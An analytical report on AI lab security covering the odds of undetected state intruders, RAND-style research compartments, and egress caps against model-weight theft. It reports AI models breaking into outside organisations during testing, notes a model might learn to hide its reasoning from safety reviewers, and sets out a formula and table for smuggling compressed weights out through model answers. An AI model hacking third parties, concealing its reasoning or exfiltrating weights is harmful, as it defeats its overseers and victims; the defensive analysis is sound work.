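A lab in the top row gets down to 5 per cent after three quiet years, but a lab in the 10 per cent row would need about twenty.

The assumption that nobody new gets in is optimistic. Suppose that at the start of the year intruders enter one in ten of the clean labs. Of the 1,000 labs, 370 are now penetrated and 630 are clean. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, 37 labs find their intruder and 333 do not. At the end of the year, 963 labs have found nothing, and 333 of them, or 35 per cent, have an intruder, up from 30 per cent before the new intrusions. A security team that finds intruders no faster than new ones arrive should become more worried with each year in which it finds nothing.

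So the estimate depends almost entirely on d, the yearly chance that an intruder is discovered, which nobody has measured for a frontier lab. If the chance of discovery were the same every day, the median of 122 days before discovery in Mandiant's espionage cases would imply a d of about 87 per cent. That figure is far too optimistic for spies in general, because the median covers only those who were found.

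Two incidents from 2026 suggest a lower chance of detection. OpenAI had warning signs for weeks before its own models broke into Hugging Face, and it conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Two of the three had not noticed (Chan, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). Three victims are a tiny sample, and none was a frontier lab. Still, Anthropic had complete records of its own tests and found the break-ins only when it went looking. A lab has no such records of a foreign spy's activity.

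Outsiders can infer even less from silence than the lab can, because the public hears of an intruder only if the lab finds it and then discloses it. If the lab has a 50 per cent chance of finding an intruder and a 40 per cent chance of disclosing one it finds, the public has a 20 per cent chance of hearing about an intruder who is there. A year without news then lowers an outsider's estimate of the chance that the lab is penetrated from 30 per cent to 26. OpenAI kept the forum break-in from the public for more than a year. KQED points out that no law forces AI developers to disclose tests that get out of control, so a developer's silence doesn't show that nothing happened.

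### Is penetration probable?

One reason to suspect that an AI lab is already penetrated is that labs have become more valuable targets. Mehta reports that in December 2026, US officials revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break certain encryption standards. Intelligence services employ thousands of people to read other countries' encrypted messages, so even a service that had ignored AI labs before would now have a reason to target them.

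Intruders also have many ways into a lab. If each employee at a hypothetical lab of 3,000 had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of losing control of an account to a spy, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 26 per cent. Suppliers add more ways in. The group that reached Mythos Preview came in through a contractor, and Hacktron started from a flaw in another company's forum software. In the SolarWinds campaign, about 18,000 organisations installed the tampered update, and the Russian group then chose about 200 of them to exploit further. A lab could be compromised in this way without anyone having attacked it directly.

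AI has also made break-ins easier. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. In 2025 a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to run much of an espionage campaign, though CBS News notes that only a small number of the attacks succeeded. By September 2026 Anthropic was warning that lone operators could run campaigns on the scale of a state's (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*). But labs can use their best models before anyone else can, and can have them look for flaws in their own systems. This helps most with code they control, and less with a contractor's laptop or a flaw they know about but have not yet fixed.

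On the other side, nobody has publicly proved that a thief has the weights of a frontier model. If several states had been inside the labs for years, one might expect a copy to have surfaced by now, or a defector to have described one. I think this is weak evidence against the kind of intruder in question, who has staff accounts and may never get near the weights. A spy service that stole a model would also have good reason to use it quietly, because revealing it would prompt the lab to look for intruders.

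Rivals' behaviour is somewhat better evidence that the weights have not been stolen. Some rivals copy American models by distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers, and they would have less reason to do this if they already had the weights. But an intelligence service that had stolen the weights might not share them with the companies doing the distilling. Distillation also doesn't reveal a lab's plans, so a state might well use both distillation and intrusion.

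Labs also spend money on security. The controls that Anthropic describes would make it harder to steal a large file, and a lab that protects its weights this carefully has probably improved its ordinary defences too. But Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that the labs "could do a lot more". Rosen said this would include cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can reach. These measures would slow the labs down, which may explain why they have not finished them.

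Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. It seems quite likely that a state has read the messages of somebody at a leading lab at some point in recent years. If five labs each had an independent 30 per cent chance of having an intruder, the chance that at least one did would be 83 per cent. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because labs share suppliers and enemies and so their chances are not independent. It is much less certain that a spy is inside a particular lab today, and estimates of 15 per cent and 50 per cent both seem defensible. The public evidence is weakest for the theft of a complete frontier model.

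### Planning for an intruder who may not exist

A lab that thinks it is probably clean can still have good reason to act as if intruders are inside, just as people buy fire insurance for houses they don't expect to burn down. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the loss it would prevent if there were an intruder, multiplied by the probability that there is one.

Suppose that a new training method gives a lab an advantage worth $200 million, that an intruder who learned it would destroy that advantage, and that some precaution would halve the chance of the intruder learning it. If the probability of an intruder is 18 per cent, the precaution is worth up to 0.18 × 0.5 × $200 million, or $18 million. At 28 per cent it is worth up to $28 million. Keeping the date of a monitoring change off a shared drive costs almost nothing and pays for itself even at 1 per cent, so the lab can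 do it without settling which figure is right. Splitting the research staff into groups that cannot talk to one another could cost more than $28 million, so the lab has to think about the probability first.

Waiting for better evidence is a poor alternative. In the 10 per cent row of the table, the probability is still 13 per cent after a decade without any sign of an intruder, and by then a frontier lab's most valuable secrets are worth little. A lab that waits and turns out to be wrong cannot get a stolen secret back. Precautions take some time and money, but even if the lab had no intruder, some of them will still hinder a later one or a dishonest employee.

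The rule is meant for planning, and it goes wrong if a lab starts to treat the intruder as a fact. At a probability of 100 per cent, the precaution in the example would be worth $100 million, more than five times what the 18 per cent estimate supports. Staff who felt sure there was a spy might also begin to suspect one another, or stop writing down things that colleagues need. A more sensible lab would assume an intruder when working out what one could learn, then use its best estimate of the probability to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

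## How can research be divided so that one intruder cannot learn everything, and what does that cost?

Splitting research staff into groups that keep secrets from one another is among the most expensive precautions a lab can take, and it is RAND's main recommendation for protecting ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it the central organising principle of insight security in a July 2026 study. Each group works in a compartment, a set of information that only named people and machines may access. An intruder who takes over a researcher's account learns what that researcher can open, which is a small part of the lab's research.

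A lab can't guard every place where an idea turns up, but it can limit how many people have the complete idea. In the hypothetical lab described earlier, each of the 3,000 employees has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of losing an account to a spy. The chance of losing a secret this way within a year is 26 per cent if everybody can read it, and about 0.5 per cent if only 50 people can. The real gain would be smaller, because spies don't pick accounts at random, and a patient intruder would work out who the 50 were and go after them.

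RAND relied on expert judgement here, as it had for weights. Twenty specialists took part in a workshop in May 2025, ten in San Francisco and ten remotely in their own time, and the team also interviewed eight experts individually. The participants judged which attacks were feasible for each class of attacker and how well the defences would work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compared the two sets of judgements to find levels where the defences were too weak or stronger than necessary.

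They listed 44 ways to steal an insight, 38 of them from RAND's earlier work on model weights. The six new ones were drawing ideas out of people in conversation, learning them from former employees, reading over someone's shoulder, watching a workplace from outside, watching it from inside, and poisoning training data so that a model reveals insights. The experts worried most about staff who take bribes, fall for tricks or talk too much at conferences. They thought that even an amateur could exploit a leaked password or a former employee. Compartments help against nearly all of these attacks because they limit what an attacker can get from any one person or machine, whatever the method.

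The study is a better guide to how secrets leak than to how protecting them harms research. Only one of the twenty participants was there as an expert in AI research and one as an expert in AI safety. Most of the others worked in some branch of security.

### Five levels of separation

RAND's scale for insights, ISL1 to ISL5, uses the same five classes of attacker as its scale for weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

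| Level | What separates the compartments | What staff give up |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Nothing; anyone who can log in can open any team's work | Almost nothing |
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | Some convenience |
| ISL3 | Codewords, written access lists and separate confidentiality agreements, which the login system enforces and the lab monitors | Their own devices, removable drives, free copying and screenshots |
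| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys, and an operating system that tracks every copy of a sensitive file | Phones in secure areas, cloud-based coding assistants, working from anywhere, unrestricted foreign travel |
| ISL5 | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | All remote work on insights, and perhaps the choice of where to live |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow one request through every level. In their example, a lab has a secret recipe for training models with far less computing power than its rivals need. Dr Chen works on the data team, which is deciding what data to gather next, and she needs to know how the recipe's savings depend on the mix of training data.

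In a lab with no protection, Dr Chen asks a colleague on the training team, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. In 2023, an intruder copied material from a forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work in much this way. At ISL1, messages are encrypted and logged, and Dr Chen needs a second login step, but she can then open the training team's files and read the full recipe. An intruder using her account can do the same with every team's files.

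At ISL2 she has no access to those files. She asks her manager, the manager asks the head of the training team, and she gets a summary of how the savings vary with the data. An intruder using her account can read the data team's own material and this summary, but not the recipe.

ISL3 turns the custom into a procedure. The training team's compartment is now called ALPINE and the data team's is SUMMIT. Someone cleared for ALPINE writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a logged channel. The monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. An intruder using Dr Chen's account still gets the summary. But an intruder who requests material from several compartments, a little at a time, leaves a pattern that the security team can notice.

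At ISL4, two people from ALPINE have to approve the request. The lab marks the summary so that a leaked copy could be traced to Dr Chen, and re-encrypts it with SUMMIT's key. Any document she writes from the summary has the same limits on copying. The summary is on SUMMIT's servers, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues slightly overstate the protection when they say that even an attacker with full control of those servers would learn nothing about ALPINE.

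At ISL5, Dr Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who may know that ALPINE exists but not what it is about. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and two people carry it to her building on a storage device. An intruder in SUMMIT has no network path to ALPINE, so a spy service would have to recruit someone in ALPINE or get into its building.

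From ISL2 upwards, Dr Chen and any intruder in her account receive roughly the same summary. For the intruder assumed here, who controls a few ordinary staff accounts, moving from ISL1 to ISL2 therefore brings the biggest improvement, and it is also the cheapest step. It is fragile, though, because it depends on managers' judgement. An intruder writing as Dr Chen can ask a helpful team leader for a bit more detail, and at ISL2 only the leader's good sense prevents them from sending it.

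The higher levels matter more if one of the intruder's accounts belongs to the training team. At ISL2 and ISL3, the intruder can open the full recipe with that account, and the activity looks like a team member's normal work in the log. At ISL4, nobody can open the most sensitive material alone, so the intruder needs a second account or a colleague who approves requests without checking them. At ISL5, the recipe is on machines with no outside connection, and an intruder who had taken over one of them would still need a way to get the information out of the building.

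A lab can also undo its own compartments by giving staff an AI assistant that can search all its code. The assistant may answer Dr Chen's question by quoting the recipe, and it will do the same for an intruder who types the question from her account. Security staff at AI companies told RAND that they are increasingly worried about this. The lab can restrict the assistant to files that the person asking may open. That doesn't help if the lab has trained the assistant on its internal documents, because the model can then reveal what it learned to users in any compartment. This is why ISL2 already includes controls on which insights go into training data.

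### When the separation depends on a cipher

ISL4 relies on encryption to keep compartments apart, and some of the encryption now in use is weaker than cryptographers had thought. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently of the other, to weaknesses in some of the encryption methods that internet traffic relies on. The trouble is in the mathematics of these methods and not in the programs that use them, so an organisation cannot cure it with a software update as it would a programming mistake, and has to switch to a different cipher.

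The companies said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. RAND had already included post-quantum encryption among its measures for ISL4. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching to it several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

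Until then, some of the barriers between compartments at the two labs may depend on the weaker methods. Outsiders cannot tell, because the companies have not named the ciphers. An intruder inside for a year may also have copied encrypted files from compartments that the stolen accounts could not open, hoping to read them later. Changing the cipher protects new files but not those copies. How much this matters depends on how long the ideas stay valuable. A plan for the next three years of research may be worth storing, but a trick that rivals will discover within six months hardly is.

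New ciphers can have weaknesses too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that an AI model had helped find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The same model helped find a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. Neither result affected any system in use, but a lab would still be unwise to let a secret worth hundreds of millions of dollars depend on one mathematical assumption. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites. This protects against a fault in one supplier's product, but if both devices use the same cipher, a weakness in it defeats both.

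Encryption has never done much against an intruder with a valid account in the right compartment, because the computer decrypts the file for whoever has logged in. It does protect one compartment from an intruder in another. The physical separation of ISL5 provides the same protection without encryption, which makes it more attractive now than when RAND published its levels.

### Staff tiers and project tents

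Compartments limit which subjects a person may see. Labs also have to decide how far to trust each person. For this, the SL5 Task Force, the industry group behind the draft standard, proposes giving every job one of five "sensitivity levels," from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of model weights.

All staff would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At the top two levels, the lab would also interview the person and their references. It would repeat the checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Obligations would also increase with level. SenL-3 staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, SenL-4 staff must give notice of travel, and custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Only custodians may enter the most secure rooms without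 an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

Such checks target people who might take a bribe or who joined the lab as spies. They do little against a stolen account, because an intruder who takes over a custodian's login also gets the custodian's level of access. The two-person rule is more useful against stolen accounts. The Task Force doubts that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a top-priority state operation, and lists this among its main open questions. A company cannot consult intelligence files. The Task Force also asks in its draft whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow the monitoring it wants.

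A lab that vets more strictly may also lose some of its best researchers. RAND's ISL5 would limit certain insights to people cleared by a single country, and many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues against barring them. For decades, companies in other industries that handle export-controlled technology have used written plans that set out what each foreign employee may access, and labs could adapt these. The plans would work best in a lab that already has compartments, because it could keep someone off one project without excluding them from the company.

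OpenAI's practice has become the best known, through a Financial Times report of July 2025 that other outlets summarised. The company divides sensitive work into "tents". Only staff whom it has "read in" to a project may see that project's code and data, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and the restriction extends to conversations. Staff working on the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, adds that the company put fingerprint scanners on doors and moved proprietary technology onto offline computers. It also vets staff more closely, and it sped up all these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

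These measures resemble parts of ISL3 and ISL4 but may have gaps. A year after the report, Hacktron's researchers reached the company's core code store through one employee's account. They did not read the code, so it is unclear whether compartments inside the store would have limited what they could see.

Much less is public about how other labs divide their research. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that both companies are restricting access to their cryptographic research. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief also contributed to the Task Force's draft, though according to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

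### What secrecy did to wartime research

The best-known example of divided research is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. At its peak it employed about 125,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wrote in a memoir that each person should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". Groves believed this rule also sped up the work, because people kept to their own tasks.

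At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, the scientists had more freedom. Groves reluctantly let its director, Robert Oppenheimer, hold a regular colloquium so that they would hear about one another's problems. This openness probably helped in the summer of 1944, when measurements showed that the planned plutonium bomb would not work. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around a different design, implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Theorists, chemists and explosives experts had to develop it together, and they tested a bomb within a year, though we can't know how long they would have taken under Groves's rule.

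Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team, was at Los Alamos that year. He had been passing secrets to Soviet intelligence since 1941, and in 1945 he gave it a detailed description of the implosion bomb. American codebreakers exposed him only in 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested a close copy of that bomb.

Fuchs worked on implosion, so he would have needed to know the central parts of the design even under Groves's rule and without the colloquium. So would Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, who worked on implosion experiments and spied for the Soviet Union independently of Fuchs. Stricter compartments could have kept other parts of the laboratory's work from both men, but that protection weakens when people change jobs. Fuchs had worked on separating uranium in New York before moving to Los Alamos, so he knew the secrets of two compartments. Although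 RAND's ISL5 treats such transfers as rare events that need a formal review and sometimes a waiting period, people who transfer still remember their earlier work.

Secrecy inside the Manhattan Project also created safety risks, as the physicist Richard Feynman later described. At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee plant that enriched uranium, nobody had told the staff that uranium dissolved in water can start a chain reaction in much smaller amounts than dry metal, and they were storing it in ways that could have caused a deadly accident. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the physics, and the engineers then redesigned the plant.

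Feynman's other story is about the young technicians who ran the calculating machines at Los Alamos without knowing what the numbers were for. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months, nine times the rate. Feynman was a gifted storyteller, and the group was also getting more practised, so the figure is not a reliable measure of how much secrecy had slowed them. But he recalled that the technicians invented better methods once they understood the purpose, and a lab with strict compartments would lose such ideas without noticing.

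The economist Daniel Gross studied secrecy on a larger scale, using the secrecy orders that the US patent office issued for about 11,000 patent applications during the Second World War. Most of the applications were in advanced fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped the office from examining the application and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention or file for a patent abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders at the end of the war, so Gross could study what companies did during and after the secrecy.

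Gross found that companies moved their patenting away from the technical classes in which they had received secrecy orders, and that the shift lasted until at least 1960, fifteen years after the war. The orders do seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but they also made it harder to turn the inventions they covered into products, and fewer later inventions built on them.

The effects in an AI lab would probably not be the same size. The orders hid inventions from everybody outside the company, while compartments hide them from colleagues, who are far fewer but more likely to use them. Part of the shift was probably due to money, since an inventor under an order could not get a patent. Researchers in a lab may still respond similarly, because people who cannot publish, or even tell colleagues what they achieved, have a reason to avoid secret projects. Those are usually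 the projects where the lab most wants good people.

### How much slower may the research get?

Among these outlets, only City AM mentions drawbacks to OpenAI's tents. Its article *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that they have frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Neither City AM nor RAND quantifies the delay, but a rough calculation shows what a lab would need to find out.

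Suppose that compartments halve the chance that an intruder learns a secret. If the probability of an intruder is 18 per cent, compartments are worth up to $18 million for one secret worth $200 million, and up to $90 million for a lab with five such secrets. If the lab spends $2 billion a year on research, that is 4.5 per cent of its research budget. At a probability of 28 per cent, compartments are worth up to $140 million, or 7 per cent of the budget.

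Suppose the lab has 500 researchers, each of them needs one fact a week from another compartment, and getting it takes two extra hours of somebody's time. The lab loses 1,000 hours a week, which is the work of 25 people, or 5 per cent of its research staff. With these invented but not absurd numbers, compartments roughly break even. The estimate leaves out the days Dr Chen spends waiting and the questions people don't ask because asking is a nuisance. In a close race with other labs, a delay may also do the lab much more harm than the wasted salaries.

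The loss depends heavily on where the lab draws its boundaries. If only one researcher in five needs a fact from elsewhere each week, it falls to 1 per cent. A lab could therefore keep the teams that already talk to each other most in the same compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest, for example, separating current models from future research plans, or general methods from those that serve dangerous abilities. They also suggest separating architecture from training data, but this may slow research if those teams have to adjust their work to each other every week.

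Even a quick answer may leave out what Dr Chen needs, because the ALPINE researcher who writes the summary for her doesn't know what her team is considering. The researcher might write that the savings disappear when less than a tenth of the data is computer code, and Dr Chen might then spend millions on more code. If she could see the recipe, she would realise that repeating the code she already has would work just as well.

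RAND's experts disagreed more about drawbacks of this kind than about the danger. Nearly all of them thought that ideas need to be strictly compartmentalized and that insiders are a major risk, and they largely agreed on what ISL1 and ISL2 should contain. They split over expensive physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded buildings. Several participants with a background in ordinary computer security doubted that these were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against states. When they discussed measures that would slow research or change a company's culture, both those who wanted strong security and those who stressed the drawbacks mostly accepted that the drawbacks were large and the danger was real. They disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify the measures, which security experts are not especially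 well placed to judge.

A lab can put off part of the decision. The measures up to ISL2 are cheap, and RAND thinks frontier labs can probably begin on ISL3 now. Shielded buildings and vetted staff take years to prepare, so a lab that might want ISL5 in 2029 has to start on them well before it decides. The SL5 Task Force aims to make this early preparation possible, so that a lab could switch to the highest level within six months of deciding to.

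### Who can still check the work?

Compartments can also hide a project from the people who should judge whether it is safe. If the secret recipe rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless to a human reader, the model might learn to hide its real reasoning. A safety team that knows how the model was trained would test for this, but a team that has only a summary without the techniques might believe the harmless-looking reasoning. The staff at Oak Ridge were in a similar position because they followed the safety rules they had and did not know which rule was missing.

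The usual reply is to put a safety specialist inside each compartment. This works for dangers that arise within one project, but less well when two projects are harmless separately and dangerous in combination, because at ISL5 nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once. A lab could exempt a few safety reviewers from this rule, but each exempt reviewer's account would be more useful to an intruder than anyone else's on the research staff.

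The lab's leaders are in the same position, because somebody has to decide which projects to fund and which results go into the next model. Midnight Blizzard read the email of Microsoft's senior leaders, and a spy in a divided lab would have even more reason to target the few people who see everything. But leaders don't need every detail. They can know how much computing power the recipe saves without knowing how it works, just as the administrators who handle Dr Chen's request at ISL5 never see its technical content.

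The more serious worry is that leaders could misuse secrecy. An executive who started a project that most of the staff would oppose could expect objections or a leak in an open lab, but in a divided lab the staff might never find out. RAND includes a protected channel for whistleblowers from ISL2 upwards, but people can report only what they know about. A stronger safeguard would be a rule that leaders cannot create a compartment on their own, and that somebody who does not report to them, such as a board member, can enter any compartment.

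Outside evaluators could do part of this job, but they need the wide access that compartments are meant to prevent. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

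OpenAI's arrangement fits more easily with compartments, because an intruder who takes over one assessor's account gets only what that assessor's scope allows. But the assessor may miss a problem outside that scope, which OpenAI helps set. Anthropic's arrangement gives evaluators a better chance of finding something the company did not think to show them. It adds only six accounts to several thousand, but the more compartments those accounts can open, the more useful they are to a spy. METR also works with both companies, so someone who broke into METR might learn about both. A lab can reduce this risk by having evaluators read sensitive material only on the lab's machines and premises, and by applying the same checks to them as to its most trusted staff.

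## How can a lab keep model weights from leaving once an intruder is inside?

Compartments do little to protect model weights from an intruder who has reached the machines that run the model, because those machines need the complete weights to answer even one question. But the intruder still has to get a copy out of the building, and the file is very large. A model with 1.8 trillion parameters (the learned numbers), each stored in 16 bits, takes up 3.6 terabytes, as much as 1.2 billion pages of plain text. A lab whose model mostly writes text could therefore limit its servers' outgoing bandwidth so that answers get through but sending the weights would take far too long.

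A limit on outgoing data suits the strong form of the assumption, in which nobody has noticed the intruder, because it slows down everyone equally, including a spy with a valid account. Unlike an alarm, it doesn't have to distinguish an intruder from a colleague. It works as long as the intruder cannot change it.

### A limit on outgoing data

Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, asked whether a lab could cap its total output below the size of the weights and still run a normal business. Greenblatt argued that if customers wanted vastly more text from the best model than it was trained on, the lab would do better to spend more on training a better model. Labs that prioritize ability over low running costs train a model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Greenblatt therefore guessed that a top model might generate roughly as many tokens in total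 as it has parameters.

The lab can also compress the model's answers. A weaker model outside the data centre, whose theft the lab could tolerate, can predict most of the wording, so the servers only have to send corrections. Greenblatt imagined a future model of 100 terabytes that writes a short book for each of the world's eight billion people. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books would come to 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. In small experiments by Fabien Roger, the corrections took somewhat less than one bit per token, and 0.1 looked unlikely without further work. At one bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the weights, leaving no safety margin.

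Greenblatt, who disclaims expertise in security, gave the idea about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the data centre in person, and a 60 per cent chance of being useful without guaranteeing protection. A later note on the same page describes the idea as less promising, because developers had begun to make smaller models that reason for longer. But the reasoning need not leave the data centre, which partly offsets the smaller size of the weights.

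A popular chatbot is a harder case than the imaginary books. If 100 million people each receive ten pages a day, the servers send out 3 terabytes of plain text daily, nearly the size of the 1.8-trillion-parameter model. Even at one bit per token, they would send out as much data as the model contains in about six weeks. A cap on total output therefore cannot protect the weights for long. The remaining protection is that an intruder can use only a small part of the traffic without anybody noticing.

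### Anthropic's limits

In May 2025, Anthropic adopted controls that limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights and can block unusually heavy traffic. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes these "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures (ASL-3 is the company's name for a level of protection). Anthropic hoped to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before somebody noticed. The company also found a side benefit in having to work out what data was leaving its systems, and why, before restricting any of it.

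Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists these limits first among ten notable controls, but Anthropic designed them to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. The report excludes state attackers and "sophisticated insiders", as does the August report. Those insiders include anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, and an intruder might be using one of their accounts.

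The limits were still in place in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next report. Anthropic had blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls, without saying which six. It has a good reason, since an intruder who knew the limit would know how slowly to send data. But outsiders therefore can't tell whether the limits would delay a thief by a week or a decade.

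A limit that relies on spotting heavy traffic works poorly against a patient thief. Stealing the model over a year requires moving about 10 gigabytes a day, which is 0.3 per cent of the chatbot's daily text. Keeping copies in more places can also make theft faster. In February, Anthropic was selling its best model directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Every data centre that holds a copy needs its own limit, and an intruder can steal from several at once. If stealing the whole model from one site would take ten years, an intruder in five such sites could take a different fifth from each and finish in two years.

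### How long would a theft take?

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, turned the problem into a formula. They assume an intruder who already controls the server and can read the weights, but cannot carry out a storage drive. The lab inspects outgoing traffic, so the intruder has to hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers to accounts that the intruder controls. The theft then takes T days:

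T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the compressed size as a fraction of the original, so c is 1/16 for compression by a factor of 16. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data.

For the 1.8-trillion-parameter model, M is 28.8 trillion bits. At ten pages of text a day, E is 240,000 bits. Brown and colleagues put N at no more than 200,000, or 0.2 per cent of 100 million daily users, because they thought a larger number would be easy to spot. They set s at 0.1. The intruder then extracts 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1, or 4.8 billion bits, a day. Without compression, the theft takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. With c at 1/16, it takes 375 days.

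The table shows how the time changes with the number of accounts and what they receive. The last column uses the paper's assumption that the lab has a 0.1 per cent chance of catching the thief each day.

| Each account receives daily | Accounts | Time at full size | Time at 1/16 | Chance of finishing unnoticed at 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 10,000 | 329 years | 21 years | under 0.1% |
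| Ten pages of text | 200,000 | 16 years | 375 days | 69% |
| Text and one image | 10,000 | 6.4 years | 147 days | 86% |
| Text and one image | 200,000 | 118 days | 7 days | 99% |

One image a day makes the theft about fifty times faster, because an image file is much larger than ten pages of text. Half an hour of speech a day would cut the time in the bottom row to nine hours. A lab that sells generated images and speech can avoid most of this speedup by producing them on separate machines. The first two rows apply if the servers that hold the main model's weights send out only text, over a line that can carry little else.

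The last column is the least reliable. It assumes a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day, or about 31 per cent a year, but the true figure is unknown. If the chance were only 10 per cent a year, the 375-day theft would succeed nine times in ten. But the formula uses the same chance of detection for 200,000 false accounts as for 10,000, which surely overstates the thief's chance of success. It also ignores the chance that the lab might detect the thief compressing the weights on its own servers.

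### A damaged copy may be good enough

Engineers compress models to run them more cheaply, but they usually stop at about a quarter of the original size because the compressed model has to work right away. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues tested how much difference this makes.

Their main test used Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the text used to train the original. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, fell from 56.5 per cent before compression to 54.9 per cent after the extra training. A model with random weights given the same training scored 25.6 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, so the knowledge came from the compressed file rather than the extra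 training.

The paper calls this compression by a factor of 16, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. The exam score also misses some of the damage. On ordinary web text, the repaired model's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to choosing among 40 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the original. Brown and colleagues did not test long programming tasks or extended reasoning, which account for much of a frontier model's value to a thief.

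Qwen2-7B, a larger model with seven billion parameters, did worse. Its exam score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent after compression by a factor of about 11. It had only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison isn't fair, but the result that favours thieves still rests on one small model. The paper also suggests that Llama-3-70B, with 70 billion parameters, might survive compression by a factor of 160. That estimate is extrapolated from how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and nobody repaired that model or gave it the exam.

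A thief may also gain less from compressing the weights, because labs often run models that are already compressed. If the file on the server uses four bits per parameter, shrinking it to 1.15 bits makes it only 3.5 times smaller.

Planning for compression to 1/16 of the original size seems reasonable, because a lab can't safely assume that a state's engineers will do worse on a frontier model than a handful of academics did on a small one. Making the weights harder to compress looks less promising, since Brown and colleagues made compression only 3 to 10 per cent harder. They also studied a scheme that keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. A thief can undo part of the rearrangement, but recovering a whole model this way proved much harder than recovering one layer.

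### The weight enclave

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* of March 2026 requires hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave the zone where the weights are kept. An intruder with a network administrator's account might be able to raise a limit set in software, but would need to enter the building to replace the hardware. The cap is meant to work even if every alarm fails. The draft also calls for labs to test the cap by attempting exfiltration themselves.

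It does not give a figure for the cap, which depends on the size of the model and how long a theft should take. Suppose a lab wants its 1.8-trillion-parameter model to stay safe for three years, by which time newer models will have overtaken it. Because a thief might compress the weights to 1/16 of their size, the cap has to make stealing them at full size take 48 years. That requires a cap of 19 kilobits per second, a third of the speed of an old dial-up modem. This is enough to send 3,000 employees about 11,000 words each per day, but too little for the output of 1,000 AI agents that each write 50 tokens a second, even at one bit per token.

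The zone behind the cap is the weight enclave. It holds the machines that need direct access to the weights for training, running or adjusting the model, or for studying its internal workings. Everything else stays in a wider secure network, and neither zone is connected to the internet.

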